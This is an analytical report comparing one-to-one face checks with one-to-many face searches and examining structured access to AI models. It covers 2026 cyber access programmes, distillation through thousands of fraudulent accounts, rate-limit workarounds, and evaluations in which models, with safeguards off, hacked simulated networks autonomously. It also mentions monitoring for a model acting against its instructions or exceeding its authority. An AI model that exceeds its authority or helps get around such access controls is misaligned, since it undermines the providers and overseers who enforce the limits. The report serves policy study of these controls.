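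The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in the week before the report came out. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was disappointing that nobody had told the regulator earlier, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and police. A lack of reported errors is therefore weak evidence that a system works well, because even a regulator in regular contact with the operators may not hear about a known fault.

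### Live cameras in London and searches of recordings

London's Metropolitan Police publishes more detail about its live cameras than most forces. Its *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) covers the year to September 2025:

| Measure | Number |
|---|---|
| Deployments | 203 |
| Faces scanned | 3,147,436 |
| Alerts | 2,077 |
| False alerts | 10 |
| Arrests | 962 |

About one scan in 315,000 produced a false alert. About one alert in 200 was wrong, compared with two in three in the earlier example of a street watchlist. The system's false alert rate was about 55 times lower than in the example. Police also found someone on the list about once in every 1,500 scans, while the example had one listed person in every 10,000 passers-by. Results can be quite different where listed people rarely pass, as the pilot at London stations showed.

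The low rate partly reflects the choice of threshold. *Operational Testing of Facial Recognition Technology*, a summary of the National Physical Laboratory's 2023 tests for the London and South Wales forces, reports no statistically significant differences between groups at some of the live system's settings. Even so, eight of the ten people falsely flagged in London were Black. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias precisely, and a fair comparison would need the ethnic make-up of the crowds and the watchlists, since the police don't place cameras evenly across the city.

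A false alert can have consequences even without an arrest. In February 2024 London officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a community worker, near London Bridge after the system confused him with someone on the watchlist. They questioned him and asked for his fingerprints before letting him go. Such a stop appears in the annual figures as one false alert, however long it lasts.

The arrests don't measure the cameras' benefit directly either, because officers might have found some of the 962 people anyway, for example by visiting their homes. The table also leaves out listed people who walked past unrecognised, since police can't normally count those they miss. Anyone who passes the camera twice counts twice in the number of faces scanned.

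Retrospective searches are growing quickly, but there is less public data on them than on live deployments. Police ran 138,720 face searches on the Police National Database in 2023 and 252,798 in 2024, an increase of 82 percent, according to Home Office figures. There is no matching annual count of wrong candidates, mistaken arrests or solved cases. Such a count would be harder to produce than London's, because an officer at a live deployment can often establish someone's identity within minutes, while an investigator with a list of candidates may never find out who was in the picture.

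### How a search result led to Robert Williams's arrest

Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit is among the best documented of its kind because he sued the city with the ACLU's help. In October 2018, a thief stole five watches from a shop. The security video showed a man in a cap who never looked directly at the camera.

An examiner at the Michigan State Police searched about 49 million photographs for the face in a still from the video. The software returned 243 candidates. An old driving licence photograph of Williams came ninth, and the examiner judged it the best match. His current licence photograph was in the same database but was not among the candidates, which should have raised doubts.

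The examiner's report carried a warning that the result was only an investigative lead and did not give probable cause, the level of suspicion that American police need for an arrest. A detective then put Williams's photograph in a line-up of six and showed the line-up to a security contractor. She hadn't witnessed the theft, only watched the same video. She chose Williams, and the detective used her choice to get a warrant.

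Police arrested Williams outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. Prosecutors later dropped the case.

The software produced a list of similar faces, as it is built to do. The more serious mistake was the detective's decision to treat the line-up as separate evidence, although it repeated the same comparison. The search had selected Williams because he resembled the man in the video, so a person comparing his photograph with that video was likely to choose him too. Phone records or a statement about where Williams was that day could have tested the lead independently.

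A more accurate algorithm might have ranked Williams lower or placed the thief first. But if the thief wasn't in the database, even a perfect algorithm running without a threshold would have returned someone else. A one-to-one check wouldn't have started the investigation, because the police would have needed a reason to suspect Williams before comparing his photograph with the video.

Detroit settled the lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and changed its rules. Its police may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search, or on a line-up that directly follows one. The rules restrict what police may do with a search result and don't change the software or the gallery.

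McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes wrongful arrests in the Florida city to a similar mistake by police, who treated candidates as probable cause instead of as leads to investigate. In a case from neighbouring Jacksonville Beach, the software reported a 93 percent match with a man who lived about 300 miles away. Such a score is the software's calculation of how similar two images are, not the probability that they show the same person, which also depends on the size of the gallery and on whether the culprit is in it.

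By January 2025 the Washington Post had identified at least eight wrongful arrests in the United States that followed face searches. The true number could be much higher, because defendants often don't learn that a search led the police to them, and some plead guilty or have their case dropped without finding out. American police forces don't publish a national count of searches, so nobody can calculate how often a search leads to a wrongful arrest.

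### Whether the public separates checks from searches

Most surveys ask who uses face recognition and why, without explaining how many records a query checks. The Pew Research Center's *More Than Half of U.S. Adults Trust Law Enforcement to Use Facial Recognition Responsibly* (2019) found that 59 percent of American adults thought it acceptable for police to use the technology to assess security threats in public spaces. Only 30 percent accepted employers using it to track attendance, and 15 percent accepted advertisers using it to see how people respond to displays.

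An attendance system compares known employees with a short list or a single record. If people worried mainly about the size of the search, they should have found attendance systems more acceptable than police cameras. Their answers suggest that they care more about who is using the technology and why, although respondents may have objected to being monitored at work rather than to the face check.

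The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Beyond Face Value* (2019) found that 70 percent of adults in Britain would let police use face recognition in criminal investigations, while 7 percent would let supermarkets use it to track shoppers. But 55 percent wanted the government to limit police use to specific circumstances.

Question wording also affects survey results. In a 2025 survey for London's mayor, 85 percent backed live face recognition to find serious offenders, people wanted by the courts and people at risk of harming themselves. The question didn't mention the millions of other people whose faces the cameras would scan. The Home Office published its own research on public attitudes alongside the laboratory's findings, according to the APCC, which represents England and Wales's elected police and crime commissioners. The APCC's statement described the database's "concerning in-built bias",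 which people who answered earlier surveys couldn't have taken into account.

Researchers could test the distinction better by keeping the operator and purpose the same and changing only the number of records. For example, they could ask half the respondents about an airport that compares a passenger's face with her passport photo, and the other half about one that compares it with photos of every passenger expected that week. Without such a comparison, the surveys can't show whether the public shares the law's distinction between checks and searches.

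### Better accuracy and the power to identify anyone

On one reading of this evidence, face searches no longer need separate rules because accuracy has improved. Idemia's algorithm made no errors within a range of thresholds, London's cameras produced ten false alerts in a year, and the worst recent British results came from software released in 2020. A legislator worried only about errors could set a maximum error rate for every system, require tests on realistic images and galleries, and apply the same rules to one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches.

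That approach would deal with some of the harm, but only if operators keep to the tested settings. British police forces had a safer threshold and asked for the old one back. Detroit's detective had a written warning that the match was only a lead. An error limit for the algorithm would also need rules on thresholds and on what counts as evidence for an arrest. Searches need those rules more than checks do because they turn people nobody had suspected into suspects.

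On the other reading, the main danger is the power to identify anyone, which grows with accuracy. Suppose police film a protest and search the footage against a national database. An inaccurate system would miss many of the protesters and implicate some people who stayed at home. A perfect one would produce a complete and correct list of those who attended. If the objection is to the list, lower error rates make the problem worse. The EU's reasons for treating searches more strictly fit this view better, because they are largely about how many people a search affects without their participation.

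The power a search gives depends heavily on the gallery. A search against a London watchlist can identify only the people police have put on it, and the force deletes the face data of passers-by who don't match. A search of the custody database can identify anyone whose arrest photograph it holds, including people who were never convicted. Passport photographs cover far more people, and Big Brother Watch found that British police searches of them rose from two in 2020 to 417 in 2023. A cap on the gallery would therefore address this objection more directly than an accuracy standard.

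Supporters of police searches can fairly reply that the searches are meant to identify people, and that a murder victim's family benefits from an accurate one. The fear of general surveillance is also partly about what a government might do later. London's figures show officers looking for people on a list, not compiling records of everyone who walks past.

But some of the harm could arise without any misuse. In a 2019 survey for the London Policing Ethics Panel, which advises the mayor, 38 percent of people aged 16 to 24 said they would stay away from events where police used live face recognition. People may not act as they say they would, and neither laboratory tests nor deployment figures can show whether they do, because someone who avoids a protest or a high street is not scanned there. Researchers could compare attendance at similar events with and without announced cameras, though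 they would need to separate the effect of face recognition from that of a larger police presence.

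## Structured access: the proposals and the access programmes that followed

The limits on face searches described so far come mostly from lawmakers, regulators and the police. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can also set limits, because it receives every request before the model answers. *Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) names this approach and defines it as a controlled interaction between a model and its user. The controls should stop people from using the model harmfully and from escaping the restrictions by altering or copying it.

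### A model as information and as a tool

A trained model is a file of weights, and anyone who has the file can inspect, copy and change it. The file is also a tool that, on suitable hardware, can finish an essay or sort social media posts. Shevlane's central point is that a developer can let people use the tool without giving them the file. He compares this to a keycard that opens certain rooms in a building.

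At the time, the debate was mostly about which parts of a model to publish and which to hold back. Publishing selectively works for facts, since a government can disclose some and keep others secret. Shevlane argues that it fails for know-how, because people who know enough to use a model well also know enough to misuse it. Microsoft researchers had this problem with DialoGPT, a 2019 chatbot, which they released without the last piece of code needed to produce text because they were worried about offensive replies. Users either got no text or found substitute code online and had the whole chatbot. A developer also can't take back a published file or stop people from passing it on.

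Lending the tool allows two kinds of control. The first, use controls, covers who may use the model, for what, and which of its capabilities they get. A developer who doesn't want a language model to give medical diagnoses could build the control into the software by removing medical text from its training data. Or the developer could vet customers and turn away those who want the model for diagnosis, which Shevlane calls a procedural control.

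His example from face recognition is Google Cloud's Vision service, which recognised only a particular set of celebrities and was open only to customers Google allowed. This is a one-to-many search in which the provider chooses the gallery. A customer could identify a film star but not a neighbour, even if the underlying software could compare any two faces. Because the restriction is on whom a search can find, Google can add or remove a name without changing the model.

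Controls on modification and reproduction prevent users from getting around the controls on use. Without them, a user could retrain the model to remove its restrictions, or train a new model on its answers. The developer therefore keeps the weights private, secures its servers against theft, and may cap the number of queries so that nobody can collect enough answers to make a copy. The developer can still allow some changes, for example by vetting a customer's request to retrain the model and doing the retraining on its own servers.

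Shevlane also covers models that run on the user's own hardware. Encryption can make a model perform well only for someone with a secret key, and the MimosaNet method makes a network so sensitive that small changes to its weights ruin it. He calls such protection an uphill struggle, since the developer can't see what happens on the user's computer.

His main example of a language model is OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI generally allowed keyword extraction, banned spam, and judged social media tools case by case. It was reluctant to let other companies build open-ended chatbots, but it would probably have accepted one that answered only mathematics questions. An application could enforce that limit by putting a few worked examples before each question, including one in which the chatbot declines to discuss politics. A provider can loosen these controls as easily as tighten them, and in November 2022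 OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT.

Structured access is broader than regulating query structure. Among Shevlane's use controls, quotas and narrow applications concern the form of the query, but most concern the user and the purpose.

### Aspects, styles and groups

*Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance* (Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson, 2024) divides an access decision into three parts. The model aspect is what is shared, such as outputs, weights or training data. The access style is what people may do with it, such as sampling outputs, inspecting the model or fine-tuning it (training it further). The access group is who gets that access, from the developer's own staff to the general public.

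They prefer this to a single scale from closed to open, which can give the impression that every increase in openness adds benefits and risks in the same way. They also warn that the styles overlap, because a user with access to one part of a model may be able to work out something about another.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, shows how the scheme works. It was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), this means it can, with the right tools, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

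| Access group | Model aspect | Access style |
|---|---|---|
| Customers without special approval | Outputs | Requests with standard safeguards |
| Users flagged as potentially high risk | Outputs | Requests with stricter refusals |
| Organisations in the top cybersecurity tier | Outputs | Requests with fewer refusals, if switched on |
| OpenAI's staff | Outputs | Internal use, with monitoring of complete runs |
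| General public | Weights | None |

The first three groups all sample outputs from the same model and differ mainly in how readily it refuses. The 2024 scheme has no separate category for this difference. It also has none for the number of requests, or for whether the model answers once or works as an agent, so anyone using it to describe query structure would have to divide sampling into several styles.

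Kembery and Reed (2024), in *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, turn the scheme into a grid. The rows are groups of users and the columns are types of access (a chat interface, an API for sampling, an API for fine-tuning and downloadable weights). In each cell, the developer records how strong the evidence is that giving that group that type of access would be safe and beneficial. Kembery and Reed want companies to commit in advance to the conditions for granting or withdrawing access, and they criticised OpenAI's safety framework of the time for mentioning trusted parties without defining who would qualify. They also expected agents to change what each type of access makes possible, and a grid drawn up today would probably need a column for agents.

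### How an interface limits a query

Other companies build Microsoft's face service into their own products. The service has separate endpoints (the addresses to which software sends requests) for one-to-one checks and for one-to-many searches of a group that the customer has enrolled. With this design, a provider can limit a customer to one type of query by opening one endpoint and closing the other, without changing the model.

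According to Microsoft's *Face Recognition Operations*, the search endpoint also limits its reply to ten candidates by default and 100 at most. It returns an empty list if nobody scores above the threshold. Each candidate comes with a random identifier instead of a name, though customers can link the identifiers to names in their own records. Customers can choose their own threshold, so the provider doesn't fully control the error rate.

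Microsoft's *Azure Face service quotas and limits* lists a limit of 20 requests a minute for free users and ten a second for standard customers. These limits apply to the number of requests, regardless of how many records each one searches. A one-to-one request compares one face with one person, while a single search request can contain ten faces and run against a group of 10,000 people, making 100,000 comparisons. A rate limit that treats these two requests alike therefore allows 100,000 times as many comparisons for the search user.

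The same limit doesn't prevent a customer from using one-to-one checks to run a slow search. At ten checks a second, the customer could compare a stranger's face with a million enrolled people in about 28 hours. To stop this, Microsoft would have to notice that the customer kept checking the same face against different records.

The service also caps the size of galleries. Ordinary groups hold up to 10,000 people for paying customers, a larger type holds a million, and a directory can hold 20 million, with more on request. The caps vary by price, so they probably reflect engineering and sales more than privacy. But they show that a provider can enforce a legal limit on gallery size with a setting it already has.

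Microsoft's separate one-to-one product, Face Check, compares a live selfie with the photograph in a digital identity document. According to Microsoft's *Using Face Check with Verified ID*, the application that requests the check receives a confidence score but no data from the test of whether the person is present. This protects the user's data, though a yes or no would reveal less. Microsoft's *Code of conduct for Azure AI Vision Face API* also makes customers responsible for "strong technical limits on inputs and outputs" in what they build.

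Most of these limits depend on knowing who the customer is and keeping a record of what they do. Microsoft offers face recognition only to customers who work directly with its account teams, and may ask them to verify their information again. Keeping records is harder for language models, because some business customers have an arrangement under which the provider keeps none of their data. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) warns that customers who want the company's more permissive models may face limits on such arrangements, especially if they reach the models through another company's platform.

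### Whether Microsoft treats checks and searches differently

Microsoft requires approval for both one-to-one checks and one-to-many searches. Customers have had to register for either since 21 June 2022, according to Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* (2022). They don't need to register to detect faces in a picture without recognising them. The EU AI Act, by contrast, treats checking an identity differently from searching for one.

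The difference appears in the uses that Microsoft approves, from which customers choose when they register. A business may use one-to-one verification to confirm somebody's identity before giving them access to a service or place. It may use one-to-many identification for:

- entry without a card or ticket
- personalising shared screens and devices, with consent
- finding duplicate or blocked users
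- searching film and television archives.

Searches therefore have more approved uses than checks. Public bodies may also use searches to find missing people, respond to life-threatening emergencies, and help prosecute or defend a suspect already in custody. The limits concern a search's purpose rather than its form, and none of the listed purposes covers an ordinary investigation in which police want to identify a thief from a picture.

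Microsoft's rules for police vary by country. It bars state and local police in the United States from the whole service, including one-to-one checks. In June 2020 it announced that it wouldn't sell them face recognition until there was strong regulation grounded in human rights. Worldwide, it also forbids police to use real-time recognition on mobile cameras, such as body-worn cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. This worldwide rule depends on both the user and the form of query, so it wouldn't stop an officer from checking a driver against the photograph on a licence. The rule may cover phone apps like the one London's police are testing.

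Microsoft's terminology is inconsistent too. Its main guidance defines facial recognition as both verification and identification, and its registration rule follows that definition. The page marketing Face Check, its one-to-one product, instead describes "a clear distinction" between verification, which it presents as based on consent, and "controversial facial recognition".

### The access programmes of 2026

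In 2026, AI companies began to restrict access to models that were good at finding and exploiting security flaws. An access programme can restrict who uses a model, what they ask about or what form their requests take.

| Programme | Start | Main terms | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's trusted access for cybersecurity | 5 February | Fewer refusals on security work for approved users | User and subject |
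| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Selected organisations only | User |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | General release, with a weaker model answering some requests | Subject |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 5 November | Specialised model for organisations with separate approval | User |

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because its hacking ability had improved sharply. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave selected organisations access to the model to secure their own software. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (Epoch AI, June 2026) found that the model was really much better at exploiting flaws, but that it was unclear how much better it was at finding them in practice. The restriction applied to the whole model, so organisations outside the programme couldn't use it even for harmless questions.

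On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, June 2026) described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The content of a request determines which model answers it, so the restriction is mainly on the subject. Unlike a refusal, this still gives the user an answer, though from a less capable model. It also complicates the idea of regulating the query and leaving the model alone, because the safeguard works by switching models.

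Anthropic continued to use both general release and restricted access. On 1 September it launched Fable 5.1 for general use and limited Mythos 5.1 to chosen organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026).

OpenAI's programme began as a pilot with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that could work on software for hours or days. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the request "find vulnerabilities in my code" might come from a programmer who wants to fix the code or from a thief who has copied it. The company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests and used automated monitors to look for suspicious activity. Because those safeguards also obstruct honest security work, it let verified users bypass some of them.

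In April OpenAI began to expand the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It added higher tiers and GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its general model trained to refuse less and to analyse compiled programs without their source code. In August it divided the programme, by then called Daybreak, into two tiers. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends Daybreak Blue for most defenders. Daybreak Red is for organisations that need the specialised models, for instance to test a system's security by trying to break into it with the owner's permission.

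According to OpenAI, approval for Daybreak takes effect only when an administrator enables it for particular users or projects, and on newer models it must also be turned on for each request. The same approved engineer can therefore ask GPT-6 Astra one question with standard safeguards and the next with fewer refusals. The per-request setting only lets users choose which permission to rely on, and it has no effect for someone without approval. It is therefore not a rule about the form of the query, though it resembles one.

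Customers may use Daybreak only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test, and they may not resell it or put it into products for their own customers. Customers need further approval to use GPT-6 Cyber. *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited the model to a small number of customers because it could make cyberattacks much worse in the wrong hands. Customers must also list the internet addresses they will send requests from.

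OpenAI treats some requests differently because of their form. It monitors all outside use of Astra that involves tools, but not requests that produce only text, for signs that the model is acting against its instructions or exceeding its authority. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) adds that the safeguards can slow, pause or stop tasks, including long agent tasks unrelated to security. When an action is flagged, ChatGPT may prompt the user to review it, while a task run through the API stops.

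None of the published terms described here relies mainly on a cap on steps or requests, although the companies could easily count both. One likely reason is that attackers and defenders send similar queries. A defender scanning a large program for flaws needs an agent that works for hours, just as an attacker does, so a cap low enough to stop attackers would also stop defenders. Companies also earn more when customers use more, so they have a reason to prefer rules about who the customer is. In face recognition, by contrast, the form of the query separates most airport checks from most police searches.

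### Who decides who gets access

Critics of structured access object that it concentrates power in developers, who may make decisions for commercial reasons and without accountability. Shevlane replies that governments can set the rules that developers enforce, as they do when they ban shops from selling alcohol to children. Governments could also require developers to give outside researchers some minimum access. He suggests a shared platform that would host models from many developers, with a separate body to decide who gets which capabilities.

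He also doubts that publishing a model spreads power as widely as people assume. Anyone who downloads it can use it as they like, but they gain no say in how others use it. Those who already have authority, data or money may benefit most. Handcuffs, for example, are widely available but mainly help the police, who are legally allowed to use them. Similarly, an employee can't simply start using an AI surveillance system on their boss.

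This is a good argument for public control over access. It is a weaker argument for control by companies, because their customers can't use the model as they like and have no say in the rules. Kembery and colleagues doubt that companies have the right incentives, and give an example of the harm restrictions can do. If a developer doesn't let people fine-tune a model for a language it handles badly, the speakers of that language lose most.

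OpenAI accepts part of the objection. In April it said it didn't think it was "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and promised clear and objective criteria. Its current terms leave more room for judgement. The company considers an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", and a paid contract doesn't guarantee approval. Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red, so an independent researcher has fewer options than a large security firm.

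The terms also change quickly. Earlier in November, OpenAI's help page gave Daybreak Blue users only standard safeguards on Astra. By the end of the month, Blue users in organisations with Red approval could get reduced refusals. The change helped users, but the company could reverse it just as quickly. The advance commitments that Kembery and Reed propose would make such decisions easier to check, though customers would still have no say in them.

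### Models that anyone can download

An access rule has no effect on someone who runs an open-weight model at home. Kembery and colleagues add that releasing a model's weights anywhere creates risks everywhere and can't be undone. It also leaves governments knowing less about how people use the model. When OpenAI launched trusted access in February, it expected that many models with strong cyber skills, including open-weight ones, would soon be widely available.

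The company replies that restricting access gives defenders time. If they get the strongest models first, they can fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools, and those flaws stay fixed after an open-weight model catches up. By April, according to OpenAI, its Codex Security tool had helped fix more than 3,000 critical and high-severity flaws. This shows that defenders can use a head start, but the figure doesn't measure how many serious flaws remain. The argument also weakens as the gap between restricted and downloadable models shrinks. Goemans and colleagues found that even a small downloadable model can match larger ones when software combines many attempts.

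Open weights matter less for face searches, because a search also needs a gallery of named photographs. A police force that Microsoft turns away can buy another company's software or use a free face model, but the body that holds the passport or licence photographs can still refuse to search them. A language model used for hacking needs no such gallery, since its targets are already online. But limits on the accounts and systems an agent can reach work with any model and don't depend on the developer.

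### One user behind many accounts

Caps on queries and rules about users fail if one person can pose as thousands of users. Companies have responded by making approved accounts harder to obtain. Individuals who want Daybreak must have a paid plan, pass an identity check and use a physical security key, a small device that proves the account holder is signing in. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to comply. The identity check includes a government identity document, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. For businesses, Forrester expects in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that such checks will tie each developer to a single organisation, which would make it harder to hide by using several.

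These checks protect the restricted tiers. The largest known case involved ordinary accounts, which are much easier to open. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese AI companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using Claude's answers to improve their own models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

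The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. At 50 requests a minute, the limit for Anthropic's lowest tier of API customers in May 2026, an account could send that many in under 15 minutes. A cap strict enough to stop the copying would therefore have stopped many ordinary customers too. The campaign's scale came from the total across accounts, which a provider can see only if it can tell that the accounts belong together.

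A provider could require an identity document from every customer. That would make mass querying harder, but people would also have to identify themselves to ask a chatbot about an illness or a debt.

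## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change how it is run

Rules on how people query language models make sense only if the same model can do much more under some conditions than under others. Researchers can test this by keeping the model and the tasks the same while changing the number of attempts, the software around the model, how much computation it may use or what it may access. Most of these experiments measure useful work, such as repairing software, and a few measure hacking.

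### More attempts at the same task

An influential early paper, *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024), tested DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, an open-weight model, on SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real faults in open-source programs. A repair counted if it passed a set of software tests. With one attempt per fault, the model solved 15.9 percent of the faults. With 250 attempts per fault, at least one repair passed for 56 percent. The best system of the time solved 43 percent with a single attempt, so repeated attempts alone allowed a weaker model to overtake it.

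The gain was large, but the result was still well below the nearly 100 percent that the formula for independent attempts would give if every fault were equally hard.

In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI, tested stronger models. They ran six models from Anthropic and OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on five sets of tasks. A model could submit up to 999 answers in one run, but the researchers ended the run once three answers in a row meant the same thing. They also compared one long run with ten shorter runs that together had the same budget.

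| Tasks | Gain from resubmitting, in percentage points | Solved in one long run | Solved in at least one of ten short runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced mathematics (FrontierMath) | 6.4 | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| Command-line work (TerminalBench) | 10.4 | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Medical conversations (HealthBench) | 14.2 | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| Software repair (SWE-Bench Pro) | 14.4 | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| Expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) | 17.3 | 41.7% | 60.6% |

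This scoring is lenient because a model gets credit for any correct answer, even if it later gives a different one. A user who saw only the last answer would usually get worse results.

A cap on attempts would have to be very low to have much effect on some of these tasks. On the mathematics and medical tasks, models needed at most three submissions to achieve 90 percent of the gain from resubmitting, compared with 12 or 13 on the expert questions. After reaching that level, they mostly repeated themselves.

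Feedback after each attempt can matter more than the number of attempts. On the expert questions, resubmitting added 25.2 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when they didn't. A provider can't always withhold this feedback, because an agent that writes code can run the code and see whether it works.

Newer models also gained less from splitting their budget into separate attempts on all five sets of tasks. On the mathematics problems, the three newest did slightly worse with ten short runs than with one long run. With only 12 problems, this result is tentative, but it suggests that a limit on separate attempts will restrain future models less than it did the model Brown and colleagues tested.

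### The same model in a different harness

A harness gives a model its instructions and tools and manages its memory. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs with nine models on nine sets of tasks, which cost about $40,000. For some sets, it compares a harness built for the task with a general-purpose one. The specialised harness did better in 11 of 12 comparisons on software repairs and 9 of 12 on reproducing the results of scientific papers.

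Some of the gaps were very large. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports figures from the leaderboard in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68 percent with the specialised coding harness and 34 percent with the general one. GPT-5 scored 46 percent with the specialised harness and 12 percent with the general one. According to the paper, these gaps are larger than the differences between models within either harness.

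*Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison by Starace in which changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 28 points on GAIA, a set of questions that require web searches and reasoning. *When Agents Fail* (2026) finds that changing the harness can also reverse the ranking of two models.

The consultancy Booz Allen found something similar for hacking. It had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished (Constantin, 2026, *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking*). A cheap harness then closed the gap between Mythos and the other models. If that result holds more widely, restricting access to one model by name gives less protection than the original ranking suggests.

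*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) questions much of this evidence. Language models can behave differently each time they are run, and ten runs of one unchanged system on SWE-bench Verified, another version of the software repair test, had produced scores up to six points apart. Most harness comparisons ran each combination only once, so they couldn't separate the effect of the harness from chance.

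Liu and Han therefore ran seven models in three widely used harnesses and repeated many of the runs unchanged. On the 45 hardest tasks, switching harness typically changed the outcome of 13 percent of tasks, and so did rerunning the same system. On a set of about 445 easier tasks, eight of twelve comparisons ruled out a difference of more than five points. But the harness OpenCode trailed by eight to nine points with one model and led by 14 with another.

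*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) reports a similar result for long AI research tasks. Three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings, and their best scores changed little.

The two sets of results are compatible if a bad harness can hide a model's ability while good harnesses give similar results. Liu and Han compared finished products that many programmers use, whereas the leaderboard's general harness used the same setup for very different tasks. Liu and Han also cite a study in which the same harness scored 19.1 percent with a minimal connection to the test and 73.4 percent with a full one, so some large "harness effects" may come from faults in the connection.

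This makes the harness a weak target for regulation. A poor harness doesn't reliably limit a model, because the user can replace it, and a good one can be simple. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, notes that mini-SWE-agent has roughly 100 lines of code. With Claude Opus 4.5, it scored 76.8 percent on software repairs, compared with 77.6 percent for a much more complex system. A licensing rule for harnesses would have to cover programs that a competent programmer could write in an afternoon.

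### Raising the token budget

Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and providers usually charge by the token. A token budget limits how long an agent can work. The number of tokens used grows quickly because an agent may reread its earlier work at every step.

Working with the company Irregular, AISI gave models up to 50 million tokens for each attempt at a hacking task, far more than most evaluators allow. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8 percent of its tasks only after the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same amount to the success rate. The larger runs still cost only about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60.

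AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports the effect as a change in time horizon, the length of task a model has an 80 percent chance of completing, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For the best models tested on hacking tasks, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens extended the horizon from roughly two hours to 14.

Agents need more tokens for tasks that take people longer. In AISI's data on hacking and software tasks, an agent uses thousands of tokens on a job that takes a person a minute, millions on an hour's job and billions on a week's job. A token cap therefore roughly limits the length of task an agent can complete. AISI's simulated attack on a small company network, called The Last Ones, would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it when limited to fewer than 30 million tokens.

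This is the best evidence for a regulator that limiting the query can limit what a model does. A token cap would cut off the longest tasks first and leave short ones alone. But the relationship between human time and tokens varies a lot from task to task, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

Outside hacking, the benefit of a larger budget depends on the task. McFadyen and colleagues found substantial gains over typical budgets on expert questions and mathematics, but much smaller ones on medical and software tasks:

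| Tasks | Typical budget, in tokens | Larger budget, in tokens | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |

The gains in software were small partly because the token budgets were already large. That doesn't explain the medical result, where using hundreds of times as many tokens made almost no difference. A token cap would therefore do little to change the quality of a chatbot's medical advice. The researchers used only one fairly simple harness, so extra tokens might help more with a better one.

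When Kapoor and colleagues switched models to a higher reasoning setting, which lets a model use more tokens before each action, accuracy stayed the same or fell in 21 of 36 comparisons. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and letting a model think longer before each step is different from allowing it more steps.

### A hardened network for $168

In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of its ten attempts. AISI then built harder simulations. The hardest, Zero Energy, imitates a company network with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in.

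AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) reports that both models broke into the network without human help in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, at a median cost of $168. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 attempts and that an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the quickest GPT-6.2 Astra run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

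Several conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so the result doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do. Nobody was defending the network during the runs, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. The exact success rate is also uncertain after only 12 successes on one network, because a model with a true success rate of 78 percent would succeed in all 12 runs about one time in 20.

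Unlike the token experiments, this one mainly shows the effect of a better model. It matters for query rules because the run cost only $168. A spending cap low enough to prevent it would also stop many legitimate jobs, and a time limit would have to be shorter than a working day.

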